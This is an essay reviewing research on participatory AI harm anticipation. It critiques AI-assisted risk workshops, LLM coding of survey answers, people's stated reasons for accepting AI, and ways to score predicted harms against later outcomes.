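Govers and colleagues report that the assistant wrote fewer than a quarter of the final ideas. If it wrote just under a quarter of the 242 entries on the chatbot boards, people wrote about 182 themselves, or 12.1 each, compared with 11.6 each for people without AI. On that assumption, nearly all the gain per person came from the AI's own entries. The AI filled gaps without displacing many human ideas, but it did not make people noticeably more productive. If the AI's share was smaller, people wrote more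 themselves. The published totals do not separate human and AI entries, though the researchers could have counted them separately because the assistant marked its notes with a symbol.

The quality scores have the same limitation, because they cover everything on a team's board. The researchers had told teams to describe risks specifically enough for a developer to act on them, and the AI was also instructed to give specific, actionable risks, in ten words or fewer. A few well-phrased AI notes could raise a team's average even if its members' own notes were no better than anyone else's. The researchers did notice that people's risks more often concerned society and the long term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model might get wrong.

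A more basic problem is that the ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and assistance, with only one team for each. If the team with an AI and an empathy map also had an unusually good coordinator, nobody could separate the two effects. Even with the methods pooled, the chatbot comparison is between three teams and three others. The reported p-values, many of them below 0.001, come from hundreds of ratings of individual entries, and the description of the analysis mentions no adjustment for entries from the same team. A test that reshuffled whole teams could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if all three AI teams had done better than all three of the others.

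The chatbot result is therefore promising, but it comes from only a few teams. A sensible next step for the company would be to repeat one combination, such as a futures wheel with and without the assistant, with a dozen or more teams in each condition.

### Calmer people and a more popular product

Participants in the chatbot teams with AI ended up feeling less anxious, more in control and more confident that they could assess risks. They also became more willing to use the chatbot or recommend it to friends and family, although their average of 2.74 was still below the middle of the scale. The analysis adjusted for participants' answers before the workshop. The kidney teams showed no significant differences of this kind.

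Govers and colleagues present these changes as improvements. Less anxiety is good if it helps people look at risks they would rather avoid, and one participant did say the risks no longer seemed unmanageable. But a company holds a risk workshop to find faults in its product, not to make participants like it more. The teams with AI had listed more than twice as many benefits, and the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives suggest that hearing about benefits can make people see less risk. The teams with AI had also written more remedies, and one participant became more confident because they thought developers were "trying hard to mitigate potential risks", but nobody had built any of the remedies on the board.

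As with sticky stories, the company can check for this by asking for ratings before and after the AI contributes. If approval rises, someone should ask which entry changed people's minds.

### How the teams used the assistant

Most teams wanted to develop their own ideas first and turned to the AI only when they had run out of ideas or were nearly out of time. They were happy to hand over dull work, and the button that sorted notes into groups was the most useful part of the assistant. Many also liked the related incidents, which made risks such as romance fraud more concrete.

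People were more doubtful about accepting ideas from the AI. One worried that the team might have come up with different ideas without its influence. Another said that the tool taught people to use the right answer instead of thinking. Asking the AI at the end has its own danger, because a team that is short of time is most likely to want help and least able to judge it. One participant reported that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions when time was short, though this is a single person's account.

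This risk is a form of fixation. Zhou and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which language models increased the number of ideas but often made them less varied and less original, because the models kept returning to common patterns. A team may not notice this, because its own list of ideas still gets longer. If twenty teams ask the same model about companion chatbots and all receive "users may become dependent", the model has added only one idea across all twenty teams.

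Govers and colleagues recommend giving the AI less to do early and more to do later. They also argue that an assistant works better when people call on it than when it interrupts them. They base the second claim on a comparison of the early assistant with the final one, but the two differed in several other ways and had different users, so participants' complaints are better evidence for the claim than the scores.

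### Structure compared with a blank canvas

The same workshops allow a rough comparison of methods. The researchers saw "a clear advantage for structured methods" in the chatbot workshops, so they did not give the kidney teams a blank canvas. The risk ratings show a less clear pattern. In the table, each futures wheel has three figures, one for each ring. Plausibility and severity are rated out of 5 and novelty out of 3.

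| Product and method | Risks | Plausibility | Severity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, blank canvas | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Chatbot, futures wheel | 33, 50, 28 | 3.69, 3.55, 3.32 | 3.40, 3.44, 3.46 | 1.83, 1.71, 1.80 |
| Chatbot, empathy map | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 |
| Kidney system, futures wheel | 14, 14, 6 | 3.79, 3.68, 2.72 | 3.95, 3.88, 3.52 | 1.93, 1.89, 1.84 |
| Kidney system, empathy map | 54 | 3.71 | 3.30 | 1.66 |

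For the chatbot, risks from the empathy map scored higher than those from the blank canvas on all three scales. The wheel produced the most risks, but raters found them no more plausible than those from the blank canvas. For the kidney system, the map produced more risks than the wheel, but the wheel's risks scored higher for severity and novelty. With so few teams, these results alone give the company no good reason to prefer either method.

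The counts may also be mislabelled. Govers and colleagues describe them as averages per workshop, but the kidney figures add up exactly to the totals for all four teams. The chatbot figures are higher than the totals for the six test teams, probably because they include the five design workshops. Only three of those eleven workshops used a blank canvas, compared with four for each structured method. If the chatbot figures are totals for all eleven, the blank canvas produced about 22 risks per workshop, the wheel 28 and the map about 20.

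Plausibility fell with each ring of the wheel, most sharply in the kidney teams' third ring, which contained only six risks. This is to be expected with long chains of consequences, but it means that an average plausibility score penalises a team for following a chain as far as the closed night helplines.

### Starting from an AI's list

Zhou and colleagues gave teams AI-generated ideas at the start. Their system simulates a group of stakeholders and has them pass risks to one another.

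1. It begins with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator.
2. A language model playing each role names other people whom the chatbot affects or who can influence it. The new roles do the same, and the system merges duplicates.
3. The system links the roles in a small-world network, in which close groups have a few connections to distant ones.
4. Each simulated stakeholder writes risks after reading those from the roles that feed into it.
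5. The system ranks the risks. One method favours those from roles with high betweenness centrality, meaning roles that often lie on the shortest path between two others, such as a parent who connects home and school.

By that ranking, the system's risks scored 3.48 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.32 for a single model and 2.98 for simulated stakeholders without the network. The researchers evaluated the system through the 108 risks, from a list of 244 collected in earlier workshops, that matched something it had written. A risk that no person had thought of had no match and could not receive a score, so these scores don't show that the system found risks people had missed. The parent's warning about relying too much on the chatbot received the top mark for novelty, but the workshop list also mentioned overreliance.

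The more relevant test involved the 11 teams of young chatbot users who read a list of risks before drawing their futures wheels. Five teams read risks from the earlier workshops, and six read the same number of risks from the simulated stakeholders. The results are averages per team.

| | People's list | AI's list |
|---|---|---|
| All risks | 15.6 | 21.1 |
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
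| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Human–computer interaction | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Failures and limits of the AI system | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Privacy and security | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The whole difference came from the outer rings. Zhou and colleagues conclude that their list helped people anticipate indirect harms, and they describe some of the differences as significant. But they don't report a significance test or how much teams within each group varied. With only five teams in one group and six in the other, one or two talkative teams could account for much of the gap.

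Some of the pattern looks like fixation on the examples the teams read. The AI's list included the risks that heavy use could overload the system and that the system could miss signs of a crisis. Teams that read it wrote an average of 3.5 risks about system failures, while the others wrote none. The people's list opened with hackers and data breaches, and its readers wrote more about privacy and security. But copying doesn't easily explain why those readers wrote fewer risks about human interaction and systemic effects, since the people's list, as published, had more risks under those headings.

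The lists also differed in style. Most entries in the AI's list were full sentences that gave a cause and an effect, while the people's list included fragments such as "Possibilities of scams". Clear sentences may be easier to extend into a chain of consequences, whoever writes them. An editor could have rewritten both lists in the same style to rule this out.

The people's list probably also includes some risks from teams that had an AI assistant. Zhou and colleagues say the list came from eight blank-slate workshops with 45 people, run by Govers and colleagues. But Govers and colleagues describe only five chatbot workshops without an AI assistant, with 26 people.

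Most importantly, every team started with a list, so the experiment can compare the two kinds of list but can't show whether having one helps. Both lists might have prompted ideas, or both might have held people back, with the people's list doing so more than the AI's. A third group with no list would show whether a blank sheet limits people, which is the question the paper begins with.

Zhou and colleagues do not propose replacing participants with the simulation, and they warn organisations not to give regulators its output as evidence from real stakeholders. They suggest using it to decide whom to invite. If a simulated mental health advocate raises serious risks, the company has a reason to find a real advocate, whose views may differ from the simulated ones.

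### Asking the writer questions

An AI can also help people express what they already know. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (Stadler, Katins and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 people to write scenarios about software that somebody needed for work. Half were user experience experts who wrote about another person, and half were laypeople who wrote about their own jobs. One third wrote without AI help, one third had an assistant that followed general instructions, and one third had an assistant whose instructions also included example scenarios with comments.

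Both assistants replied only when the writer pressed a button, and they gave short suggestions or questions, such as what slowed the writer's work down. Two researchers scored the scenarios out of 100 for qualities such as clarity, structure and usefulness to a reader. Scenarios written with the general assistant scored 16.6 points higher than those written without an assistant (p = 0.04). With the other assistant, the gain was 4.8 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75).

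Stadler and colleagues suggest that the general assistant left people more freedom, while the one with examples sometimes pushed them towards solutions and ever smaller details. That fits the preference for hints in the chatbot workshops. But the two assistants did not differ significantly (p = 0.20), and the researchers call their result preliminary. The scenarios were about work software rather than the harms of AI, and the scores measured how well people wrote, not how many effects they thought of.

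Laypeople did about as well as the experts, and often gave more specific accounts. A teacher listed the tasks that used up the day, while an expert invented a student with generic needs. This is a good reason to offer writing help to people who have relevant experience but rarely write stories, such as a carer who has watched ten families drift apart. An AI could ask questions such as "What did the daughter do next?", which would draw on the carer's knowledge without suggesting a harm.

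An assistant's questions also affect what people write. The researchers found 105 passages that followed from the assistant's suggestions, in the work of 31 of the 40 people who had an assistant. Some writers replied as though they were chatting, with "Okay" or "Yes", and left readers to guess the question. An analyst who finds "twice a day" in a story about the companion chatbot can't tell what happens twice a day, or whether the writer would have mentioned it unprompted. The company should save every question beside the text that followed it.

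### A rule for each stage

The rules below apply when the company wants to learn what people think. They are based on what participants preferred and on the need to know whose ideas the company has collected. No study has tested a complete set of such rules.

The AI should not show participants any benefits, harms or remedies until they have given their own ideas. Organisers can still ask the AI who else the chatbot might affect, then invite some of those people, and have it check the description of the chatbot for words that give away an answer. They can also use it to generate a list of harms and keep the list sealed until later.

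While people are working, the AI should respond only when they ask, and should begin with a question or the name of a neglected area. For example, it could ask "Who else hears these conversations?" and let the group think of a daughter, a contractor or an insurer. If that doesn't help and the group wants a complete idea, the AI can write one on a note, which should be labelled as the AI's there and in every later table. The AI can sort notes into groups at any time, as long as the people who wrote them can move them back. In the last fifteen minutes, the facilitator should switch off requests for ideas and leave any gaps for the next stage.

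After people have finished, the organisers should save the board, ask everyone to rate the chatbot, and only then open the sealed list of the AI's ideas. Each person first works alone, marking each idea as already considered, new and plausible, or wrong, with a reason. One idea on the list should be plainly wrong, such as a harm caused by the chatbot's camera when the description says it has none. Anyone who accepts that idea is probably accepting the rest too easily. The organisers can then add related incidents, let the group discuss the list, ask for a second rating, and count the additions separately from the first board.

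If the company only needs a list of risks, the AI can contribute from the start, as long as people check its entries and those entries stay labeled as the AI's. Without the labels, a manager may later read that "participants were worried about dependence" when they had only left an AI's note on the board.

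## Coding the answers and reading the reasoning in them

Suppose two hundred people have answered the company's questions about the companion chatbot. One wrote "He'd stop ringing me" and another wrote "You'd lose touch with your kids". Both answers express the same worry, but they stay separate in a spreadsheet until someone gives them the same label. Researchers call this labelling "coding". It lets them count free-text answers, and it requires them to judge what each writer meant.

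### From free text to codes

Coding usually starts with open coding, in which researchers read a sample of the answers and make up labels as they go, such as "less contact with family". They then write a codebook, which defines each label and gives examples and rules for borderline cases. In closed coding, they apply the finished codebook to all the answers without adding labels.

In *Particip-AI*, three researchers separately drew up codebooks from the answers of 80 of the 295 participants, then merged them, keeping only what all three accepted. They coded those 80 people's answers by hand, then used the language model GPT-4 to apply the codebook to the rest. A single researcher coded the short answers about which groups would gain or suffer most.

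A codebook based on 80 people can miss rare remarks. If one person in a hundred would say that a machine should never tell anyone "I love you", there is a 45% chance that none of the 80 says it. When the remark turns up later, under closed coding it gets the nearest label or none. The company should include an "other" label and have somebody read everything under it.

### Measuring agreement

If two people code the same answers separately, they can find out whether the codebook is clear. The percentage of answers on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because two people labelling at random would agree on some. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

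κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each applied the label at random, but as often as they actually did. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 answers is about privacy.

| | Second coder: privacy | Second coder: not privacy |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: privacy | 30 | 10 |
| First coder: not privacy | 10 | 50 |

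Two coders who each apply a label to 40 of the same 100 answers might agree on 80 of them. By chance, they would both apply the label to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of answers and both withhold it from 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. GPT-4's agreement with the human coders in *Particip-AI* ranged from moderate to substantial.

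The 20 disputed answers are more useful to the company than the kappa. Perhaps one coder writes "privacy" whenever somebody tells the chatbot a secret, while the other does so only if the secret gets out. Once the coders agree on a rule, they should test it on new answers, since they will remember the old ones. A high kappa shows only that two people read the answers the same way, and two engineers may share a misreading that a carer would have noticed.

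### Coding with a language model

In their 2025 survey about ten uses of AI, Mun and colleagues used OpenAI's gpt-4o to code all 985 reasons people gave for their answers and all 985 conditions under which they would change their minds. Using a model makes a job of this size affordable and avoids coder fatigue. But a model can repeat the same misreading hundreds of times, and such errors do not cancel out as the sample grows.

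To check the model, three people coded 100 of the answers separately and then settled their differences. Mun and colleagues compared the result with the model's labels using Gwet's AC1, which has the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement in a way that works better for rare labels. For rule-based reasoning, which means judging an action by a rule or value instead of by its results, the people and the model agreed on 89 of the 100 answers and would have agreed on 27.6% by chance, according to the paper's appendix. AC1 is therefore (0.89 − 0.276) / (1 − 0.276) = 0.85, which they class as almost perfect agreement.

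Kappa for the same answers would be only about 0.60. The appendix figures imply that the people and the model both found rule-based reasoning in about 11 answers, only one side found it in another 11, and neither found it in 78, so most of the agreement was about answers without it. For estimating how common a rare kind of reason is, the overlap matters as well as the score.

The paper has appeared in two versions, with a different model coding the same participants' answers in each. One answer could get several labels.

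| What would change the person's mind | First version (o1-mini) | Published version (gpt-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: how well the system works, including bias and privacy | 53.3% | 53% |
| Societal impact: effects on people and society, such as job losses | 42.3% | 36% |
| Usage: how people use it, including supervision and misuse | 31.8% | 40% |

Societal impact and usage changed places even though the answers were the same. The share of reasons about an AI lawyer that appealed to fairness fell from 62% to 41%. Switching models may not be the only cause, because Mun and colleagues may also have changed their instructions to the model. They ran gpt-4o at a setting that allows some randomness, so a second run of the same model might label some answers differently.

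The published percentages also conflict. The paper reports societal impact at 45% for the five jobs and 37% for the five personal uses, but 36% overall, which is impossible if all three are shares of the same answers. Functionality therefore probably does rank first, but the order of the other two is unreliable. The company could run two models on its own answers and have a person read every answer on which they differ. It should also record the exact instructions and the model version, or nobody will be able to repeat the coding.

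### One answer, several harms

Even when coders agree perfectly, their results can depend on the harm taxonomy they use. Suppose the widower's daughter writes, "It knows him better than I do now." Coders could label this sentence differently under a different taxonomy.

| If the taxonomy has a type for | The coder reads the answer as | And the company might |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The chatbot holds too much information about him | Delete transcripts after a month |
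| Relationships | He no longer confides in his daughter | Have the chatbot suggest that he ring her |
| Dependence | He relies on one product for understanding | Limit how long he can talk |
| Benefits as well as harms | At last somebody knows him well | Leave it alone |

Suppose forty people each name one harm. Ten write about leaked data, ten about lost contact with family, ten about bad medical advice, and ten write something like the daughter's sentence. If the taxonomy has only privacy, relationships and health, the coder has to put the last ten somewhere among those types. If they all go under privacy or all under relationships, that type becomes the leading concern, with half of the answers. If the taxonomy also has a type for dependence, the four types tie, and the entropy of the coded answers rises from 1.5 to 2 bits even though the answers themselves are the same.

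A better question can prevent some of this ambiguity. *Particip-AI* followed each question about harm by asking which groups would suffer most. If the daughter had answered "me", the coder would have had a reason to choose the code for relationships over the one for privacy. When an answer remains unclear, the analyst can give it two labels or mark it as ambiguous, and report how much the totals change under each reading.

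### Stated reasons and real ones

If the daughter opposes the chatbot and says her father would stop ringing, her answer shows that she thought of this effect and is willing to offer it as a reason. It is much harder to know whether it caused her opposition. She may have disliked the chatbot as soon as somebody suggested that her father was lonely, and thought of the phone calls only when she had to explain her answer on the form.

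Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't tell what produced their judgements. They reviewed experiments in which something affected people's behaviour but they couldn't report it. In one, people afraid of snakes heard what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up when they saw a slide warning of an electric shock, but not when they saw pictures of snakes. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who believed the sounds meant nothing. But when asked directly how frightened of snakes they were, their answers didn't show less fear.

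Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgement may be working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than remembering how they reached it. This can give the right answer, especially when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, as the phone calls are. Hardly anyone would mention the order of the questions, even if it had changed their verdict, because it is neither noticeable nor a plausible cause.

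The best-known experiment in the paper concerned stockings. People chose among identical pairs, and their choices depended partly on where each pair lay, but they gave other reasons. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on such mistaken explanations, offers three possible accounts of what happened. The position of a pair may have made it look brighter, so that the chooser gave the real reason for the choice, though it rested on a mistake about the stockings. The chooser may not have known the cause and supplied a false one. Or the chooser may have taken "why?" as a request to justify the choice and looked for something good to say about it.

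A survey that asks why a product should or shouldn't exist invites justification even more openly. This isn't a problem if the company wants arguments for its impact assessment, because the strength of an argument about phone calls depends on the facts behind it, not on what first put the daughter off. But it matters if the company concludes that fixing the problem with phone calls will win her over.

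The argument is also narrower than many people assume. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own feelings, judgements and plans better than observers do. The errors are about what caused them. If the daughter reports feeling relieved and then guilty, the company has no special reason to doubt that she felt that way.

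Nearly thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the earlier paper's legacy mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent research on consciousness but no experimental programme was continuing its work. The strongest recent evidence for the opposing view comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In five studies with 1,144 people, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices.

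The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Some participants considered only one attribute, which made the task easier, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were worse at working out the weights than the participant was. This matters because, as *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* explains, people could give accurate reports by drawing conclusions from their own behaviour, without any direct view of the process. Participants were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes, such as whether they had used a shortcut.

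These findings are more compatible with Nisbett and Wilson than they seem. Morris and colleagues put all nine attributes on the screen, so the causes they asked about were noticeable and plausible. They did not test whether people would notice if an attribute's position in the list influenced them. Somebody who has just made 100 similar choices has also had more practice than somebody who decides once whether an AI should teach children. The daughter may well be right that the phone calls matter to her. She may be less reliable about how she weighs them against her father's better sleep, and unable to tell whether the wording of the form affected her.

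### Reasons for accepting and rejecting AI

In a survey by Mun and colleagues, 197 people gave their verdicts, their reasons, and what would change their minds. The survey provides some of the most detailed evidence on how people explain their judgements about AI. It covered jobs requiring different levels of education and personal uses with different risk levels under the EU AI Act.

| Use of AI | Education or risk level | Should be developed | Confidence (1 to 5) |
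|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketer | No qualification | 63% | 4.03 |
| Interviewer for government benefits | High school | 58% | 3.84 |
| IT support specialist | Some college | 83% | 3.92 |
| Primary school teacher | Bachelor's degree | 38% | 4.10 |
| Lawyer | Doctoral or professional degree | 52% | 3.88 |
| Healthier food swaps | Low risk | 90% | 4.09 |
| Nutrition optimiser | Limited or low risk | 93% | 4.06 |
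| Summaries of health research | Limited risk | 89% | 4.01 |
| Lifestyle coach | High or limited risk | 81% | 3.75 |
| Digital medical advice | High risk | 67% | 3.82 |

Among the personal uses, approval mostly fell as the legal risk rose. The education a job requires explains less of the difference in approval among jobs. It had a small negative effect overall, but the most popular job, teaching children, was in the middle of the range. Something about that work seems to have mattered more than the degree it requires.

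Most people gave cost-benefit reasons, which appeal to results such as wider access to medical advice. These appeared in 91% of the answers about IT support and 93% of those about the nutrition optimiser. Rule-based reasons were most common for the schoolteacher (30%), followed by the lawyer (22%). Mun and colleagues estimated that, with the other features of the answers held constant, approval was 23 percentage points lower when an answer gave a rule-based reason and 16 points higher when it gave a cost-benefit reason.

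The two kinds are not always easy to tell apart, however. One person thought it immoral for an AI to try to sell people things, which is clearly a rule. But the paper also cites the remark that people need human interaction "in order to learn properly" as an example of rule-based reasoning, even though it is a prediction about results. If the model coded many such remarks this way, some of the 30% for the schoolteacher are people who expected children to learn less. The company could run a trial to test that expectation, but not to settle whether it is immoral for a machine to sell things.

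Mun and colleagues suggest that people agree more when they reason in the same way, because the two AI uses with the most cost-benefit reasoning also had the least disagreement. But disagreement on a yes-or-no question is lowest when nearly everyone gives the same answer, and these two uses had some of the highest approval. The pattern may therefore only reflect the link between cost-benefit reasoning and approval. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need a use that nearly everyone rejects.

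The form of the question may also have produced part of that link. People explained their verdict after giving it, so some were probably justifying a decision they had already made. The word "because" in the prompt is also easy to follow with a consequence. Somebody who approves of a nutrition app will mention better meals, since no familiar moral rule requires anyone to build such an app, whereas many rules about what people owe to children can support an objection to an AI teacher. Mun and colleagues mention the shortage of rules in favour of AI as a possible explanation in their first version.

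A researcher could test this by first asking half of the sample what went through their minds, without using the word "because", and only then asking for a verdict. If people who approve give rule-based reasons much more often in that half than in the other, the original question was failing to elicit them.

Participants also completed questionnaires about their empathy, their moral values and their willingness to harm one person to save several. Their scores had almost no relation to the kind of reason they gave. Mun and colleagues infer that people's reasoning depends more on the use of AI they are judging than on their character. An analyst should therefore be wary of dividing participants into people who follow rules and people who weigh results, because the same person may reason one way about an AI schoolteacher and the other way about an AI meal planner.

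### Who approved

Women and other participants who were not men gave approval rates about 15 percentage points lower than men's across all ten uses and 24 points lower for the jobs, after allowing for the other characteristics that Mun and colleagues recorded. Approval was higher among people who used generative AI more often, by roughly 7 points for each step on a six-step scale of use. This may be because using AI makes people like it, or because people who like it use it more.

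Approval was 2 to 2.5 points lower for each additional point on the "AI ethics" scale, which runs from 3 to 21. Mun and colleagues describe this as the effect of understanding AI ethics, but they did not test anybody's knowledge. They scored people on how far they agreed with statements about themselves, such as that they are always alert to the abuse of AI. Wary people would very likely score higher and approve less, so the result does not support the idea that a course in AI ethics would turn people against AI.

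### Asking what would change the verdict

The advantage of asking about conditions rather than reasons is that the answer is a prediction someone can check. For example, the daughter might write that she would accept the chatbot if it rang her whenever her father sounded ill. The company can then describe that version to her and ask whether she would accept it.

The condition under which participants would change their minds can also reveal a rule that is missing from their stated reason. One participant thought the lifestyle coach should be developed because it might improve some people's health, but would change their mind if it "caused harm to even one person". The reason is about results, but someone who weighed only results would not give up a benefit to thousands because of one injury. A company that read only the reason would expect this participant to accept a small risk.

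The conditions under which people would switch their verdict also help to separate fixable objections from others. For the jobs, people mentioned effects on society slightly more often than how well the system worked. One participant would have turned against the AI teacher if schools used it to replace teachers and save money. A rule about staffing might meet that objection, but better software would not. About 7% of the answers in the published version named no condition or said nothing would change the verdict. That share may be too low, because asking "under what circumstances" people would switch implied that there were some.

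A study reported in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives some outside support for the importance of functionality. It found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a personal approach. This would also fit the low approval of the AI teacher, since many parents think a teacher has to know the child.

People may be wrong about what would change their minds, just as they may be wrong about their reasons. Mun and colleagues did not test the stated conditions by going back to people with altered versions. The company could do this by showing half of the people who reject its chatbot a version that meets their own condition, and the other half a version that meets somebody else's. If 50% of the first half change their verdict and 20% of the second half do, the conditions are useful evidence of what changes people's minds. If 35% do in both,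 people are responding to any improvement at all, and their stated conditions are a poor guide to which improvement to make.

### Watching people reason

Instead of asking for reasons afterwards, researchers can have people think aloud, saying whatever goes through their minds as they work. This avoids part of Nisbett and Wilson's objection, because speakers report what they are thinking and don't have to explain its cause. A father might recall his son's favourite teacher, hesitate, and only then say that he dislikes the AI teacher. On a form, he might have written only that children need human contact. The recording shows that the memory came before the verdict, though it may not have caused it. Think-aloud recordings also let Nahar and colleagues catch a participant asking whether to just copy a story.

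Thinking aloud has its own distortions. Some people fall silent at the difficult moments, and others perform for the listener. Influences that speakers never notice are also missing from the recording.

A recorded group argument shows how people respond when someone challenges their reasons. Suppose a carer tells the daughter that men like her father stop phoning anyway, and she agrees but immediately objects to the chatbot's price. Her opposition probably didn't rest on the phone calls, unless she agreed only to be polite. But people also defend positions because they have taken them in public, so a recording may make their opinions look firmer than they are.

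The other approach is to measure the same person's judgement more than once, because people may not remember what they thought before. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions. Many changed their views, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. If the company asks people at the end of a workshop whether the discussion changed their minds, some who did change their minds will honestly say no.

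Mun and colleagues tried repeated measurement in a second survey of about 200 people, which they report only in an appendix. Each person gave a verdict on one of the ten uses, listed benefits and harms much as in *Particip-AI*, and then gave a second verdict. Listing benefits and harms made almost no difference. The clearest exception was the lifestyle coach, where approval fell by 20 percentage points. Only 20 people assessed it, so that is a net change of about four people, and with ten uses and several measures for each, chance alone could produce a few results like this. The listing may also have caused the drop, because the description mentioned that insurers could receive the coach's health data, and some people may have grasped what that meant only when they had to list harms.

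People's verdicts may have stayed the same because they had already considered the main effects before first answering, because they listed effects that suited a verdict they had no intention of changing, or because they wanted to look consistent. To find out which effects matter, the company could ask for a verdict, give each person one randomly chosen fact, and ask again. Some would learn that insurers can buy the transcripts, others that the chatbot cuts calls to relatives by a third, and others something irrelevant, such as where the company has its offices. Comparing the groups would show which facts change people's verdicts on average, even if nobody could explain why. It would not show the reason for any one person's verdict, so the company would still need to read what people wrote.

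## Checking how well the exercises anticipate real effects

Once the company has coded the answers, it knows what people expect from a companion chatbot and some of their reasons. To learn whether those expectations were right, it would have to keep a record of them, sell the chatbot for a few years and compare them with what happened. Researchers seldom set out to do this. Barnett and colleagues identified five main purposes in the 59 computing papers they examined, and none was to check an old scenario against later events. However, they searched for forward-looking papers, so they could have missed some that made this kind of check.

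### Why few people keep score

Organisers often claim only that an effect is plausible, which later events can't easily disprove. Barnett and colleagues write that scenarios do not predict the future but help people think about uncertainty. But they also quote the philosopher Philip Brey, who argues that glimpses of what may happen allow "better anticipation of the future" than having no idea. Researchers could test this claim about accuracy by comparing people who did an exercise with people who didn't.

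The delay also makes the exercise hard to check. If the eight participants imagine life in 2031, someone has to find their list that year and compare it with what happened. By then the researchers may have moved on to other work, and thirty updates may have turned the chatbot into a different product.

A prediction can also change the outcome, either by prompting people to prevent a harm, perhaps with a gentle way to close accounts, or by helping to bring about what it predicts. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) gives the example of Moore's Law, the expectation that the number of transistors on a chip will double about every two years. The computer industry used it as a roadmap and so helped make it come true. An insurer that reads the story about discounts for nightly chats might likewise decide to offer them.

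### What the company could measure

Suppose the company seals two lists of predicted harms on the day it launches the chatbot. The eight participants wrote one, and two engineers wrote the other in an afternoon. Three years later, researchers who have seen neither list look for the chatbot's real harms in complaints, court cases and interviews with users' families. They find 20, which coders then match against the lists. The figures below are invented.

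| Measure | What it counts | Eight participants | Two engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Harms on the list | 40 | 12 |
| Recall | Real harms that appear on the list | 12 of 20 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| False alarms | Listed harms that did not happen, leaving out those that nobody can judge yet | 20 of 32 (63%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Lead time | Median time from the list to the first known case | 19 months | 6 months |
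| Use in decisions | Listed harms that led to a recorded change in the product | 6 of 40 (15%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

The participants anticipated twice as many real harms as the engineers, including slower ones, but they also gave the company more to check. If checking each listed harm takes a day, the company would spend 3.3 days per real harm on the participants' list and 2 on the engineers' list. The participants' list is still the better choice if the six extra harms it identifies include a death.

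Recall, the share of real harms that participants listed, is misleading by itself because a list of a thousand harms would include nearly everything. Vague entries also inflate recall, since "privacy problems" fits any leak. Coders should therefore count a match only if the entry identifies who is harmed and how. They can also compare the list with the real harms of an unrelated product, such as a fitness app. If participants anticipated 60% of the harms of the AI system they discussed, but also "anticipated" five of the app's 20 harms, a good part of the 60% probably comes from entries that would fit almost anything.

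Prevented harms need separate treatment. If the company acted on four of the participants' 20 false alarms, excluding those four makes the false-alarm rate 16 of 28, or 57%. This may be too generous, because some of the four harms might never have happened anyway. A rival's chatbot without the same remedies provides a rough check. If its users suffered one of these harms, the participants probably deserve some credit for the warning.

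A false alarm isn't necessarily a mistake, either. A harm with a one-in-twenty chance of happening will usually not happen, and a participant who called it plausible was right. To test people's sense of probability, the company has to ask for percentages and score them. The Brier score is a common choice:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability someone gave, and o is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a participant gives each of 20 harms a 10% chance and two of them happen, the score is (2 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01) / 20 = 0.09. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. But the score covers only harms on the list, so leaving out the worst one doesn't make a participant's score any worse.

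Incident databases could supply some of the real harms. Tang and colleagues' records include 346 incidents from May 2023 to October 2024 and another 1,688 from the following twenty months. Anyone who kept a list of harms predicted in autumn 2024 could compare it with the second group. Tang and colleagues used the earlier data to build software that matches products with relevant past incidents, then tested it on later products. A language model rated the software's choices above a simpler system's in 85.3% of comparisons. This shows that the choices still looked relevant for newer products, but not that anyone had foreseen a harm.

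A database will also miss many of the effects that worry the widower's daughter. It records incidents and controversies that somebody reported, and journalists don't report that a woman now phones her father only on Sundays. To detect such effects, the company would have to survey families before and after the launch, ideally alongside similar families who don't use the chatbot.

### Going back to old lists

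Conservationists have done a follow-up that AI researchers could copy. In 2009, a horizon scan, a search for important issues that few people yet know about, identified 15 topics. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reassessed them in *Ten years on*. Five had become much more important, among them microplastic pollution and synthetic meat. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged.

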